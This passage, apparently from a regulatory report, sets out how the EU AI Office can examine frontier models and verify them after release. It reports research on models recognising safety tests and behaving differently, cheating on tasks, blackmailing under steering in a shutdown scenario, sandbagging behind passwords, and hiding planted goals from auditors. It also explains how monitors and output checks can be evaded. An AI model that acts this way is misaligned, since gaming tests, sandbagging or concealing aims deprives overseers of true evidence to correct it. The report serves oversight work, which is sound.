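All these calculations assume that the model behaves in a test as it would with a customer. This has become harder to assume, because models increasingly notice when someone is testing them. The UK's AI Security Institute published new findings on 2 December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix Tech. The accompanying technical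 report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the Institute had expected.

A model can consider whether it is in a test without concluding that it is, and it may behave the same way in either case, so the 96% figure is easy to misread.

Anthropic's reporting from November comes closer to addressing behaviour. Anthropic used the model's internal activity to judge whether awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, and found that it had in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the pseudonymous writer cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether the awareness made the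 model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a reader can't correct the safety results for the effect of awareness.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Fable 5.2 on a task that tempts models to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a sentence explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made hardly any difference for Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. This outside experiment covered one task and took a few days, and its author calls the result very tentative, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, a regulator who tested Fable 5.2 only with the extra sentence would have found about a fifth of the cheating rate seen without it.

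In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. They compared six models' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use, in long tasks where an agent comes across a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose of the test shifted the results substantially, and telling it an incorrect purpose shifted them substantially the other way. The gaps were largest in the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test.

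The two findings are compatible, since the sentence in the Fable experiment also hinted at what the test measured. The AI Office therefore can't assume that every test result is too optimistic, because a model that misunderstands a test may look less safe than it is.

Chinese models have the same problem. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that within a few months they went from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as their American rivals. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional.

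Test recognition is a greater risk for safeguards that rely on the model's own conduct, such as training it to refuse or to respect restrictions, than for a separate filter that only sorts text into harmful and harmless. Such a filter should treat an examiner's request the same as an identical request from a customer. Test recognition can also distort the comparison with and without safeguards, because a model that deliberately does badly with its safeguards off would seem not to need them.

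A model can still recognize a test when the Commission uses its power to have the provider switch off its logs. Switching them off can hide the test's contents from the provider, but the model still receives the examiners' requests, which may contain clues such as a scenario that is too tidy or a company with no history.

One response is to make tests more realistic. The AI Security Institute has used Petri, an open-source testing program, to build a tool that simulates the conditions in which companies use a model. Another is to measure the effect directly by running the same test with different hints about its purpose, as Hsu and Arnesen did. Examiners can rely more on the results if they barely change, but should report the whole range if they change a lot.

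Discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test is a poor solution. If a model mentions the possibility of a test in 96% of 500 runs, only 20 remain. Even if none of the 20 shows a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 14%, and the model may have recognised the test in some of those runs without writing it down.

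## Examining weights and internal activity

A model that recognises a test may change its replies, and an examiner who sees only the replies may not notice. An examiner with the weights can also record every intermediate number the model computes to produce those replies. The Commission can order a provider to give this access, but working out what the numbers mean is harder.

### Training probes on activations

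Examiners can train activation probes as providers do, including probes for properties the provider does not monitor. To train a probe for deception, for example, they need a set of honest answers and a set of deceptive ones.

They can also check the probes that providers use as safeguards. If they have a probe's weights and threshold, they can run the model on their own requests, calculate the probe's scores and see whether the service flags the requests it should.

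A probe learns whatever separates its two sets of examples. If the deceptive answers are longer, it may detect length rather than deception. Even a correct score shows only that the model represents something. The model may not act on it, as with the small network from the first section.

Good labelled examples can be hard to find, so Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tried using single neurons as detectors. A neuron is a unit that computes one activation, as h did in the small network. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what made them active and what they added to the model's output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

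### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what the examiner thought of looking for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns from a large collection of the model's activations, without labels, and produces its own list of things to look at. It rewrites each list of activations h as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary:

h ≈ f1·d1 + f2·d2 + … + fn·dn

Each d is a fixed list of numbers, the same length as h, and each f shows how strongly the corresponding feature is present. Training penalises the autoencoder for using many features at once, so nearly all the f values are zero for any token.

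Suppose h = (3, 3, 1), and the dictionary contains d1 = (1, 1, 0) and d2 = (0, 0, 1). Then h = 3·d1 + 1·d2. If the texts in which d1 is strongest are all about pathogens, the examiner labels d1 "pathogens".

That label is a guess and can be wrong. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that were active when a model had to name the colour of grass, and both seemed to mean "green". Suppressing one changed the answer to "red", but suppressing the other had no effect because it mainly concerned the numerical codes that programmers use for colours.

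The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of similar-looking features and asked which feature in each group would change the model's answer. On a scale from 0 (the right feature always ranked first) to 1 (always last), Claude scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activated each feature, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. Information about what each feature influences later in the model improved the score to 0.355 at best. If an examiner reports only that a "deception feature" was active, the AI Office should therefore give the finding little weight.

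A dictionary can also lack the feature an examiner needs, particularly if the concept was rare in the texts used to train the autoencoder.

### Steering the model

Steering tests whether an activation pattern causes a behaviour. The examiner runs the model on pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, for example whether they mention a test, and subtracts one set of activations from the other. The result is a list of numbers v, which the examiner adds while the model handles a new request:

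h′ = h + α·v

A positive α pushes the model towards the property, and a negative α away from it. The examiner compares the replies with and without the push. If a model behaves well in a safety test but badly once the examiner has suppressed its awareness of the test, the original result probably made the model look safer than it is.

Anthropic used steering to study a scenario in which an AI assistant is about to be shut down and could blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognises this as a test and refuses to blackmail the person. When the researchers strengthened one feature related to desperation, the model blackmailed the person. Strengthening similar-looking features did not have this effect.

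A result like this shows that a model can produce the behaviour under artificial pressure, but not how often, if ever, it does so in ordinary use. If the pressure is too strong, the model's replies may become incoherent, or it may behave in ways that have little to do with the property under study.

### Comparing weights before and after training

An examiner who has the weights from before and after safety training can look for what the training changed. A change in a single weight, say from 0.31 to 0.29, means little because it could have happened for any reason. The examiner instead compares larger parts, such as neurons, by what each one responds to and what it adds to the output, and lists those that changed most.

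Shone and Dunlap compared models neuron by neuron in this way. They found neurons behind several planted behaviours, including backdoors, which appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. They also built auditing methods that find such behaviours from the weights.

Comparing two versions of a model could show the AI Office whether an update that the provider called minor had changed how the model refuses requests. But the comparison reveals only differences, so it would miss a flaw present in both versions. The provider must also have kept the earlier version. The method probably works best after narrow training, which tends to leave clear traces. Months of varied training may change so much that the examiner cannot identify the relevant changes.

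### Training the model further

An examiner can also attack a safeguard by fine-tuning the model and measuring, for instance, the share of dangerous requests it still refuses after 10, 100 and 1,000 training steps. O'Brien and colleagues used this approach to show that models trained on filtered data resisted attack much longer than models with other safeguards.

The test is especially useful when a provider claims to have removed knowledge from a finished model, a process researchers call "unlearning". Shone and Dunlap examined the unlearning of cybersecurity knowledge in public models. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it, and some seemed to work much like a backdoor.

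If a model answers dangerous questions after fine-tuning, the examiner has to work out whether the training restored knowledge the model already had or taught it something new. The examiner can check this by training the model on some facts and testing it on others. Suppose the examiner has 200 unrelated facts, each with a four-option question, and the model scores 25% on all of them, which is what guessing would give. The examiner trains it on the first 100 facts. If its score on the other 100 rises to 70%, the model must have known many of them already, because the training did not contain them. If the score stays near 25%, the knowledge may be missing.

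Someone with better examples or more computing power might still break a safeguard that survives the test, so a report needs to include the training data, the number of steps and the settings used.

### Translating activations into text

The newest of these methods produces sentences that an examiner can read. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model to work together. The first copy receives the activations for one token and writes a short explanation. The second receives only the explanation and tries to reconstruct the activations. Training rewards them for a close match, measured as

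fraction of variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error) / (error from always guessing the average activations)

A value of 0 is no better than guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The researchers reached values between 0.6 and 0.8.

This formula does not reward an explanation for being true. The explanations contained many false claims about the text the model was processing, and the share of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training. For instance, when the model processed a passage on Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims were more reliable when they concerned the general theme rather than details, or when they recurred over several tokens.

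The explanations are still useful as leads. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English requests in another language. In one case it answered in Russian, and the explanations showed that it was treating the user as a Russian speaker well before it replied. The researchers therefore looked for faulty training examples and found some in which the request had been translated into English but the answer had not. An examiner could use the same procedure, as long as the final evidence is the training data and not the explanation.

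Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the method to look for cases where a model is aware of being tested but doesn't say so. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the explanations pointed to awareness of testing in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned it. Among 50 transcripts of real coding work, the method flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations. But the researchers warn against treating these figures as the true rate of awareness. The AI Office could use the percentages to decide which of two tests looks more realistic to a model, but not to correct a test score.

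### Four teams and a planted goal

These methods are hard to evaluate on ordinary models because nobody knows what there is to find. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) therefore planted a goal in a model and asked four teams to discover it.

The model was a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. The goal concerned reward models, which are programs that score a model's replies during training. The researchers first trained the Claude variant on texts that included invented documents about a supposed Oxford study. According to these documents, the study listed 52 errors that all reward models make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then taught the variant to exploit 47 of these errors and conceal that it was doing so. It put chocolate in unsuitable recipes and would not admit why.

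Three of the four teams found the goal. They had the model's weights and training data, and they used sparse autoencoders, searched the data, and tried to trick the model into revealing the goal. The fourth team could only send the model requests and did not find the goal.

The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, which contained the invented study, so access to the weights may not explain their success. Later work by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggests that the data mattered a great deal. AI agents that repeated the search succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the invented documents and failed with one trained on other text. The autoencoder may have worked partly by helping the agents search for incriminating documents.

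AI agents that could use the text explanations and talk to the model sometimes identified the goal without any training data, whereas sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. But the result depended on which layer the researchers read the activations from. Explanations from a later layer mentioned individual habits, such as the chocolate, without connecting them to reward models.

Agents with all the training data did worse than agents with only the first part, which contained the invented study. Those with all the data seemed to assume the fault came from the later stages of training, so they mostly searched there.

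The AI Office should therefore ask for training data as well as weights when it investigates a suspected hidden goal. The implementing regulation does not name training data in its list of what the Office can access, so the Office may need to request it under Article 91.

### AuditBench and later comparisons

A single planted goal is a small sample. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and scepticism towards AI regulation. They trained each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B in four ways, combining one of two kinds of training data (example conversations or documents describing the behaviour) with one of two methods to stop the model from confessing.

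An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, then investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Sends messages and sets instructions | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | Has the model continue raw text, outside the usual chat format | 58.0% |
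| User sampling, with a helper model | Has the model write what a user might say | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | Forces the first words of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Petri | Supplies transcripts from an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Pushes the activations towards honest answers | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools uses the model's activations. But a provider's public service may not let customers force the first words of a reply or bypass the chat format, so the AI Office should specifically request these functions. Without the helper model, which writes a varied set of prompts, the same three techniques did no better than chat alone.

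White-box tools helped with some models. On those that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, the tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%. Sparse autoencoders helped the agent identify one model's opposition to AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 with chat alone. But the agent identified it in 15 of 16 runs using text completion with a helper. On models with the stronger training against confessing, white-box tools made the agent slightly worse on average.

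Sometimes the agent had the evidence but misread it. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Honesty steering did harm because the models often reported faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads.

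For models that had learned from examples and had the stronger training against confessing, the average success rate was only 22.2%, and no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. A provider that wanted to hide a behaviour could use similar training. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and better investigators would probably find more. But the planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise gradually during normal training, so the figures cannot be used to predict how an examination of a commercial model would go.

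*How to train your model organism* (2026) had an AI agent look for biases planted in models. Without white-box tools, the agent's success closely followed how often the models mentioned the bias in their written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79). Examiners therefore need white-box tools most when a model leaves its motives out of its written reasoning.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports success on all seven AuditBench models tested with a method that fine-tunes only a limited number of a model's weights. The researchers had screened 13 models and kept the seven that clearly showed their planted behaviour, so the result is little evidence of how well the method works on subtler cases.

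### Models trained to hide an ability

When a provider claims that a model can't do something dangerous, the model may be underperforming on purpose. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether examiners could notice this. One team at the British AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models. Two hid their abilities unless the input contained a kind of password, and three were honest. Two of the honest models and one of the hiding ones had odd habits designed to mislead the examiners. A second team had to work out which models were hiding their abilities.

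The hidden abilities were hard to spot because the two models had learned to imitate a weaker one. In one question, a model had to count the musical instruments in a list. It correctly answered 11 when given the password, but without it made an ordinary-looking mistake and answered 8. The weaker model it imitated answered 6.

In the first phase, the examiners had 160 working hours. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, but could not train the models. They classified one of the five models correctly. They were confident that only one model was safe to release, but it was one of the two hiding abilities. Their deception probes correctly flagged one of those two, but also raised false alarms on honest models, partly because of a habit of using double negatives. The examiners did not trust the probes enough to rely on them.

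In the second phase they had another 80 hours and could train the models. They now classified two of the five correctly, which is still poor. But training on a single correct solution to a test question brought out the full ability of one of the hiding models, and work after the game showed that it did the same for the other. Some honest models also improved, however, so a jump in the score did not prove that a model had been hiding anything.

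This ambiguity matters less to a regulator. If a model's score on a dangerous task rises from 20% to 60% after one example, the AI Office should base its risk assessment on the 60%, whatever caused the rise.

The method requires correct solutions to the task being examined, because training on other tasks did not bring out the hidden abilities. In the game, a stronger model provided these solutions, but for the most capable models human experts might have to write them. A model that hides its abilities for reasons of its own might also be harder to unlock than one trained to respond to a password.

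### How well researchers understand models in late 2026

If researchers could read a model's internal calculations directly, examiners would depend much less on these indirect tests. Many researchers had given up on reading individual neurons because a neuron often responds to several apparently unrelated things. In October 2026, Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this pessimism was largely mistaken. Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate cases. In one open model, roughly 90% of the cases had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata calls these audits preliminary and notes that the figures depend on what counts as one job.

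Other work supports this. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) found that a model's activity can be described about as concisely with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), part of Anthropic's programme for visiting researchers, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

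Goodfire's follow-up paper in November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), measured how many neurons matter at a time. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), pointed out that this measurement left out a part of the model that is always active. With that part included, the model had kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%.

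The reply also applied the 2.9% limit to 23 models. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. The smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed about 14,000 neurons per token, and the largest about 286,000. A 500-token reply from the largest model therefore involves about 143 million activations. Even if each neuron has a clear meaning, an examiner has to work out how the neurons combine to produce a refusal or a lie.

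The companies have meanwhile become less ambitious about explaining whole models. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned from reverse-engineering networks to more practical problems (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic on 3 December 2026 in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team there had mainly wanted to understand networks completely, but now concentrates on work that can help with safety within about 18 months.

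One reason for the change is that monitors that read a model's written reasoning may now miss more. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic already runs monitors that translate activations into text, but does not yet consider such tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The AI Office should not treat their results as conclusive either, especially since it will usually know less about a model than its developer does.

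### Which claims an examiner can check

White-box evidence is much better at refuting a provider's claim than at confirming one. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind makes this point about hidden aims. He is optimistic that interpretability can show that a model is misaligned, but thinks that a failure to do so "tells us little" (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Whatever the Odds*). Part of this limit is permanent, because some hidden behaviours provably escape every efficient inspection under standard cryptographic assumptions.

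The table applies to the model and service that the examiners inspect, which may not be the ones customers use.

| Provider's claim | Status today | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "We have installed a monitor and it is running." | Verifiable | Examiners can send requests that should set it off, recalculate its scores from the activations and compare them with the log. |
| "Our safeguard withstands fine-tuning." | Partly verifiable | Examiners can disprove this by breaking the safeguard. If it holds, they have ruled out only the attacks they tried. |
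| "We removed dangerous data before training." | Partly verifiable | Further training can expose knowledge that is still there. But the weights contain no list of training documents, so examiners also need the filter and the data, and the model may have inferred missing facts from other texts. |
| "The model lacks this dangerous capability." | Partly verifiable | Training on correct solutions can bring out a hidden ability. If the score stays low, a better method might still raise it. |
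| "The model has no hidden aim." | Not verifiable | Examiners may find an aim and disprove the claim. But current tools miss many planted behaviours, so finding nothing is weak evidence that there is nothing to find. |

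## Checking the model in use after release

An evaluation covers one version of a model. The provider may later train the weights further, adjust a filter's threshold, rewrite the model's standing instructions or compress the weights to save money. For example, Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology safeguards about two months after the model's public release.

Before the AI Office relies on an old test result, it has to know whether customers still get the model it tested. Four technical methods can help it check, and their costs differ widely. None of them can show whether a change made the model more dangerous, so the Office also depends on reports from providers, their staff, their customers and outside experts.

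### Committing to the examined weights

The cheapest method uses a hash function, H, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always produces the same string, and nobody can feasibly find a second file that produces it too. During the evaluation, the provider picks a long random number r and computes, in front of the examiners,

c = H(weights, r)

The Commission keeps c, which is called a commitment. Months later it can ask the provider to "open" the commitment by producing r and the weights now in use. The examiners calculate the hash again, and if it equals c, the weights have not changed. In the small network from the first section, changing d from −2 to 2 would produce a completely different string.

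The random number prevents c from revealing anything about the model. Without it, a competitor who suspected that the provider was reselling a public model could hash the public file and compare the result with c.

Hashing two terabytes of weights takes about 33 minutes at one gigabyte per second. Finding the right file to hash is harder, because a provider could keep an untouched copy for inspections and serve its customers a different version. Examiners would need to hash the weights on the machines that answer customers, and choose those machines themselves. If 10% of the machines ran different weights, a random check of 30 machines would find at least one of them about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9^30).

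A hash also doesn't show whether a change is trivial or serious. A provider that compresses its weights gets a new hash even if the model behaves almost identically, so it should commit to every version it plans to use. It can commit separately to its filters and settings, so that a routine filter update doesn't affect the comparison of the weights.

### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a sealed area whose memory even the computer's owner cannot read or alter. The chip can then sign a statement, or attestation, about which software it is running. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used this to connect a test result to the model that later answers customers:

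1. An enclave starts from published software and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a statement identifying both.
2. The provider and the auditor check the signature. The provider uploads its model in encrypted form, and the auditor does the same with the test, so neither sees the other's material.
3. The enclave runs the test. It publishes the overall result in a public log, with signed hashes of the model, the test program and the test data.
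4. When the service later starts up, another enclave loads the model, compares its hash with the one in the log, and stops if they differ. Customers get a signed statement with each reply that links it to the tested model and its result.

This would solve two problems from earlier sections, because the provider cannot read the examiners' test and the examiners never hold the weights. It would also catch honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version.

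The prototype was slow. It ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights on Amazon's cloud and produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor. A 500-token reply would take about four and a half minutes instead of two and a half seconds. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. Much of the difference arose because the enclaves could use only ordinary processors. Schnabl and colleagues expected graphics processors that support enclaves to reduce the overhead to about five times. But the largest models need many graphics processors, and the researchers noted in 2025 that enclave protection did not yet extend across several of them.

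A provider could have a compressed version of its model tested but run the full version for customers. The hardware can prove that the compressed version was made from the full one, but not that both refuse the same requests. In the prototype's general-knowledge test, the compressed model scored 51.4% and the full model 58.9%, although other differences in the set-up may have contributed to the gap.

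Everyone involved also has to trust the maker of the secure hardware, and researchers have found ways to attack several kinds of enclave. Amazon supplied the hardware for the prototype but also develops AI models, so the AI Office would probably want a different supplier when it examines Amazon's models.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A provider can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a reply came from the committed weights, without revealing the weights or asking anyone to trust a chip. The provider rewrites the model's calculation as a long list of equations and proves that it knows secret numbers that satisfy all of them.

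For the small network, the equations would require that the five weights and r hash to c, that h = max(0, a·x1 + b·x2 + c′), and that the score is d·h + e. The network's third weight is written c′ to distinguish it from the commitment c. The examiner would see the request, the score and the commitment, but none of the weights.

The obstacle is the amount of computation, because the proof has to cover every step of a calculation with billions of weights. Schnabl and colleagues describe this approach as orders of magnitude slower than theirs. If a proof took 1,000 times as long as the reply, proving a ten-second reply would take almost three hours.

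The AI Office would need proofs for only a sample of replies. It could send 100 requests from ordinary customer accounts and demand the proofs afterwards, when the provider can no longer change its answers. If another model had produced 5% of all replies, the chance of catching at least one would be about 99%. But proofs for the largest commercial models are probably still too expensive for regular supervision.

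### Comparing a service's replies with a reference

Examiners can also compare replies from the service with replies from a trusted copy of the model. Because a model's replies are partly random, the two sets will differ even if the service is running the same model, so examiners have to decide whether the difference is larger than chance would explain.

The best-known early version is a 2024 test by Gao, Liang and Guestrin. As *CertClaim* (2026) explains, it has both models continue passages from Wikipedia and calculates the "maximum mean discrepancy" between the results. In squared form, this is

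MMD² = S(service, service) + S(reference, reference) − 2·S(service, reference)

where S is the average similarity of two replies drawn from the collections in brackets. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, and two replies have a similarity of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The reference answers "red" 80% of the time and the service 50% of the time. The three averages are then 0.50, 0.68 and 0.50, and MMD² = 0.50 + 0.68 − 1.00 = 0.18. If both models had the same habits, it would be zero apart from chance. To allow for chance, the examiners can shuffle the replies between the two collections many times and check whether the real value is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones.

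With an average of ten replies per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of about 77% across various alterations to the model. Gao and colleagues then tried it on 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 gave replies that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had released. A difference does not prove fraud, since a host may have compressed the model.

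*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a later method, which scores each reply from the service and finds its rank among replies from the claimed model. If the service runs the claimed model, every rank is equally likely, whereas a different model's replies tend to cluster at certain ranks. The method relies on the auditor having a faithful reference copy of the claimed model, including its settings.

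That assumption is a problem for outside auditors. According to *API-TAIL* (2026), providers choose how randomly the model picks its words, add standing instructions and change their software, usually without documenting any of it. *CertClaim* finds the same weakness in several recent methods. They compare the service with the claimed model in only one configuration, so they can mistake an honest change of settings for a different model.

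A dishonest provider could also substitute a cheaper model for only a small share of requests, which *API-TAIL* identifies as the hard case. If the share is 2%, an examiner who sends 100 requests has a 13% chance of never encountering the substitute, and a few odd replies among 100 are easy to miss. A provider that recognises the test prompts could send them to the right model. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) also warns that methods based only on outputs often perform poorly against realistic kinds of substitution.

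The AI Office is better placed than most auditors because it can demand the settings and access to the weights. However, it should send its requests from ordinary accounts. If the reference copy runs on the provider's computers, the Office should first check that copy against a commitment.

### Filters, monitors and current EU practice

A service can keep the same weights for a year and become much less safe because someone has switched off a filter. The methods differ in whether they would reveal this:

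| Method | What it can establish | Main drawback | Does it cover filters and monitors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The weights are the ones examined | Examiners must reach the machines in use | Only if the provider commits to them too |
| Attestation | A reply came from the tested model | Trust in the hardware maker, and slow in the 2025 prototype | Only those that run inside the enclave |
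| Zero-knowledge proof | A reply came from the committed weights | Far slower than attestation | Only if the proof includes their calculations |
| Output comparison | The service's replies differ from the reference | Honest changes of settings can look like substitution | Only where they change the replies to the test prompts |

A comparison based on Wikipedia passages would not reveal that a biology filter had stopped working. Staged access and account checks depend partly on decisions by the provider's staff, so none of the methods can fully cover them.

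Neither the AI Act nor the Code requires a provider to use any of these methods to prove which model its customers get, and there is no public sign that the AI Office has used one. But when the Commission orders access to a model, it could reasonably require a cryptographic commitment as one of the conditions, since hashing the weights would take the provider almost no effort.

### Updates to the Model Report

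Article 89 allows the AI Office to "take the necessary actions to monitor" whether providers comply (*Article 89*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). In practice, the Office has to rely on the provider for much of what it learns after release.

Signatories of the Code must update a Model Report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for the model's safety has been materially undermined. Examples in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* include further training, access to new tools, a serious incident or near miss, and better test methods that cast doubt on the old results. If the provider changes the model deliberately, it must finish the new risk assessment and update the report before customers get the changed version. The AI Office receives the updated report, with a changelog, within five business days after it is confirmed.

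For its most capable models, a signatory must also send an update at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model's abilities and behaviour have not changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as at least as safe as one already assessed.

The weak point is that the provider is the first to decide what "materially" means. Raising a filter's threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 does not change what the model can do, so a provider could treat it as routine maintenance. But each Model Report must list foreseeable conditions under which the case for safety would no longer hold. If the provider lists its filter catching less than 95% of a fixed set of harmful requests as one of these conditions, a fall to 90% clearly calls for an update. The AI Office should therefore insist on measurable conditions when it reads the first report.

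Providers that have not signed the Code have no such timetable, so the Office has to ask them about changes or find out some other way.

### Monitoring after release

Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports that, two days before the Commission's powers began, senior officials said AI developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks. The Code already required its signatories to monitor models after release. Its suggested methods include user feedback, rewards for people who report flaws, searches of public forums and known malware, and logging that protects users' privacy. Signatories must consider these methods but can choose others. They must also monitor the model in any of their own products that run on it, such as a chatbot.

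Providers must give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. This lets the evaluators repeat the comparison with and without safeguards after each major update. The requirement does not apply to models that count as similarly safe to, or safer than, an assessed model.

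A signatory may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its rules for responsible testing, and it normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of a finding. The AI Office can therefore learn of a broken safeguard from a published study even if the provider wanted to keep it quiet. But the provider chooses the evaluators, using criteria it writes and publishes.

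### Serious incidents

For its signatories, the Code turns the duty in Article 55 to report serious incidents into deadlines, which run from the moment the provider learns that its model was involved:

| Harm to which the model led, directly or indirectly | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying its own weights out | 5 days |
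| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadlines also apply if the provider only thinks it reasonably likely that its model caused the harm. The first report covers what happened, who was harmed, which model was involved and what the provider is doing about it. Until the incident is resolved, the provider sends an update at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved and must contain an analysis of the cause, including any safeguard that failed or that someone bypassed. That analysis may be the best evidence the AI Office gets on a safeguard, because it describes a real failure rather than a simulated one.

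The deadlines start when the provider learns of an incident, which creates a perverse incentive. If criminals use a model to break into a hospital network in March and the provider finds the conversations in June, a report five days later is on time. A company that monitors its service poorly will also have fewer incidents to report, because it will learn of fewer. The Code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media and research papers, and to tell users and other companies how to report them.

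There is little official guidance on model providers' duty to report incidents under Article 55. The European Commission's draft guidance on incident reporting, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), covers high-risk AI systems but not this duty. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that an OpenAI agent's attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in summer 2026 was reportable, but that future incidents may not be.

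### Complaints and whistleblowers

Companies that build products on a model often notice changes before a regulator does. The firm in Lyon with the hiring tool might run the same 500 test questions every week and find that the model now answers 30 it used to refuse. Article 89 gives such "downstream providers" the right to complain to the Commission about a breach of the model rules. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), they must submit a signed form, explain why they qualify, and give enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged breach.

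Complaints cannot be anonymous. The Commission keeps the file for ten years after the case closes, and the company under investigation can get access to it for its defence, as PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* points out. Few small firms will want to accuse a supplier they depend on. The general complaints form, open to other people and organisations, covers AI systems but not breaches of the model rules.

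If the Commission opens formal proceedings after a complaint but finds no grounds for a fine, it must let the complainant comment before it closes the case. The Commission can reopen a closed case if its decision relied on incomplete or misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks have changed significantly.

Staff can report things that outsiders cannot see, such as an order to relax a filter during a busy week. According to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies have been able to use the AI Office's whistleblower tool since late November 2025. The European Commission says on its *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page that people can send documents and answer follow-up questions anonymously through a secure inbox.

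Legal protection against retaliation has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025), but it may do little for an engineer employed in California. Anonymity also offers less protection when only five people knew about the change.

### Alerts from the scientific panel

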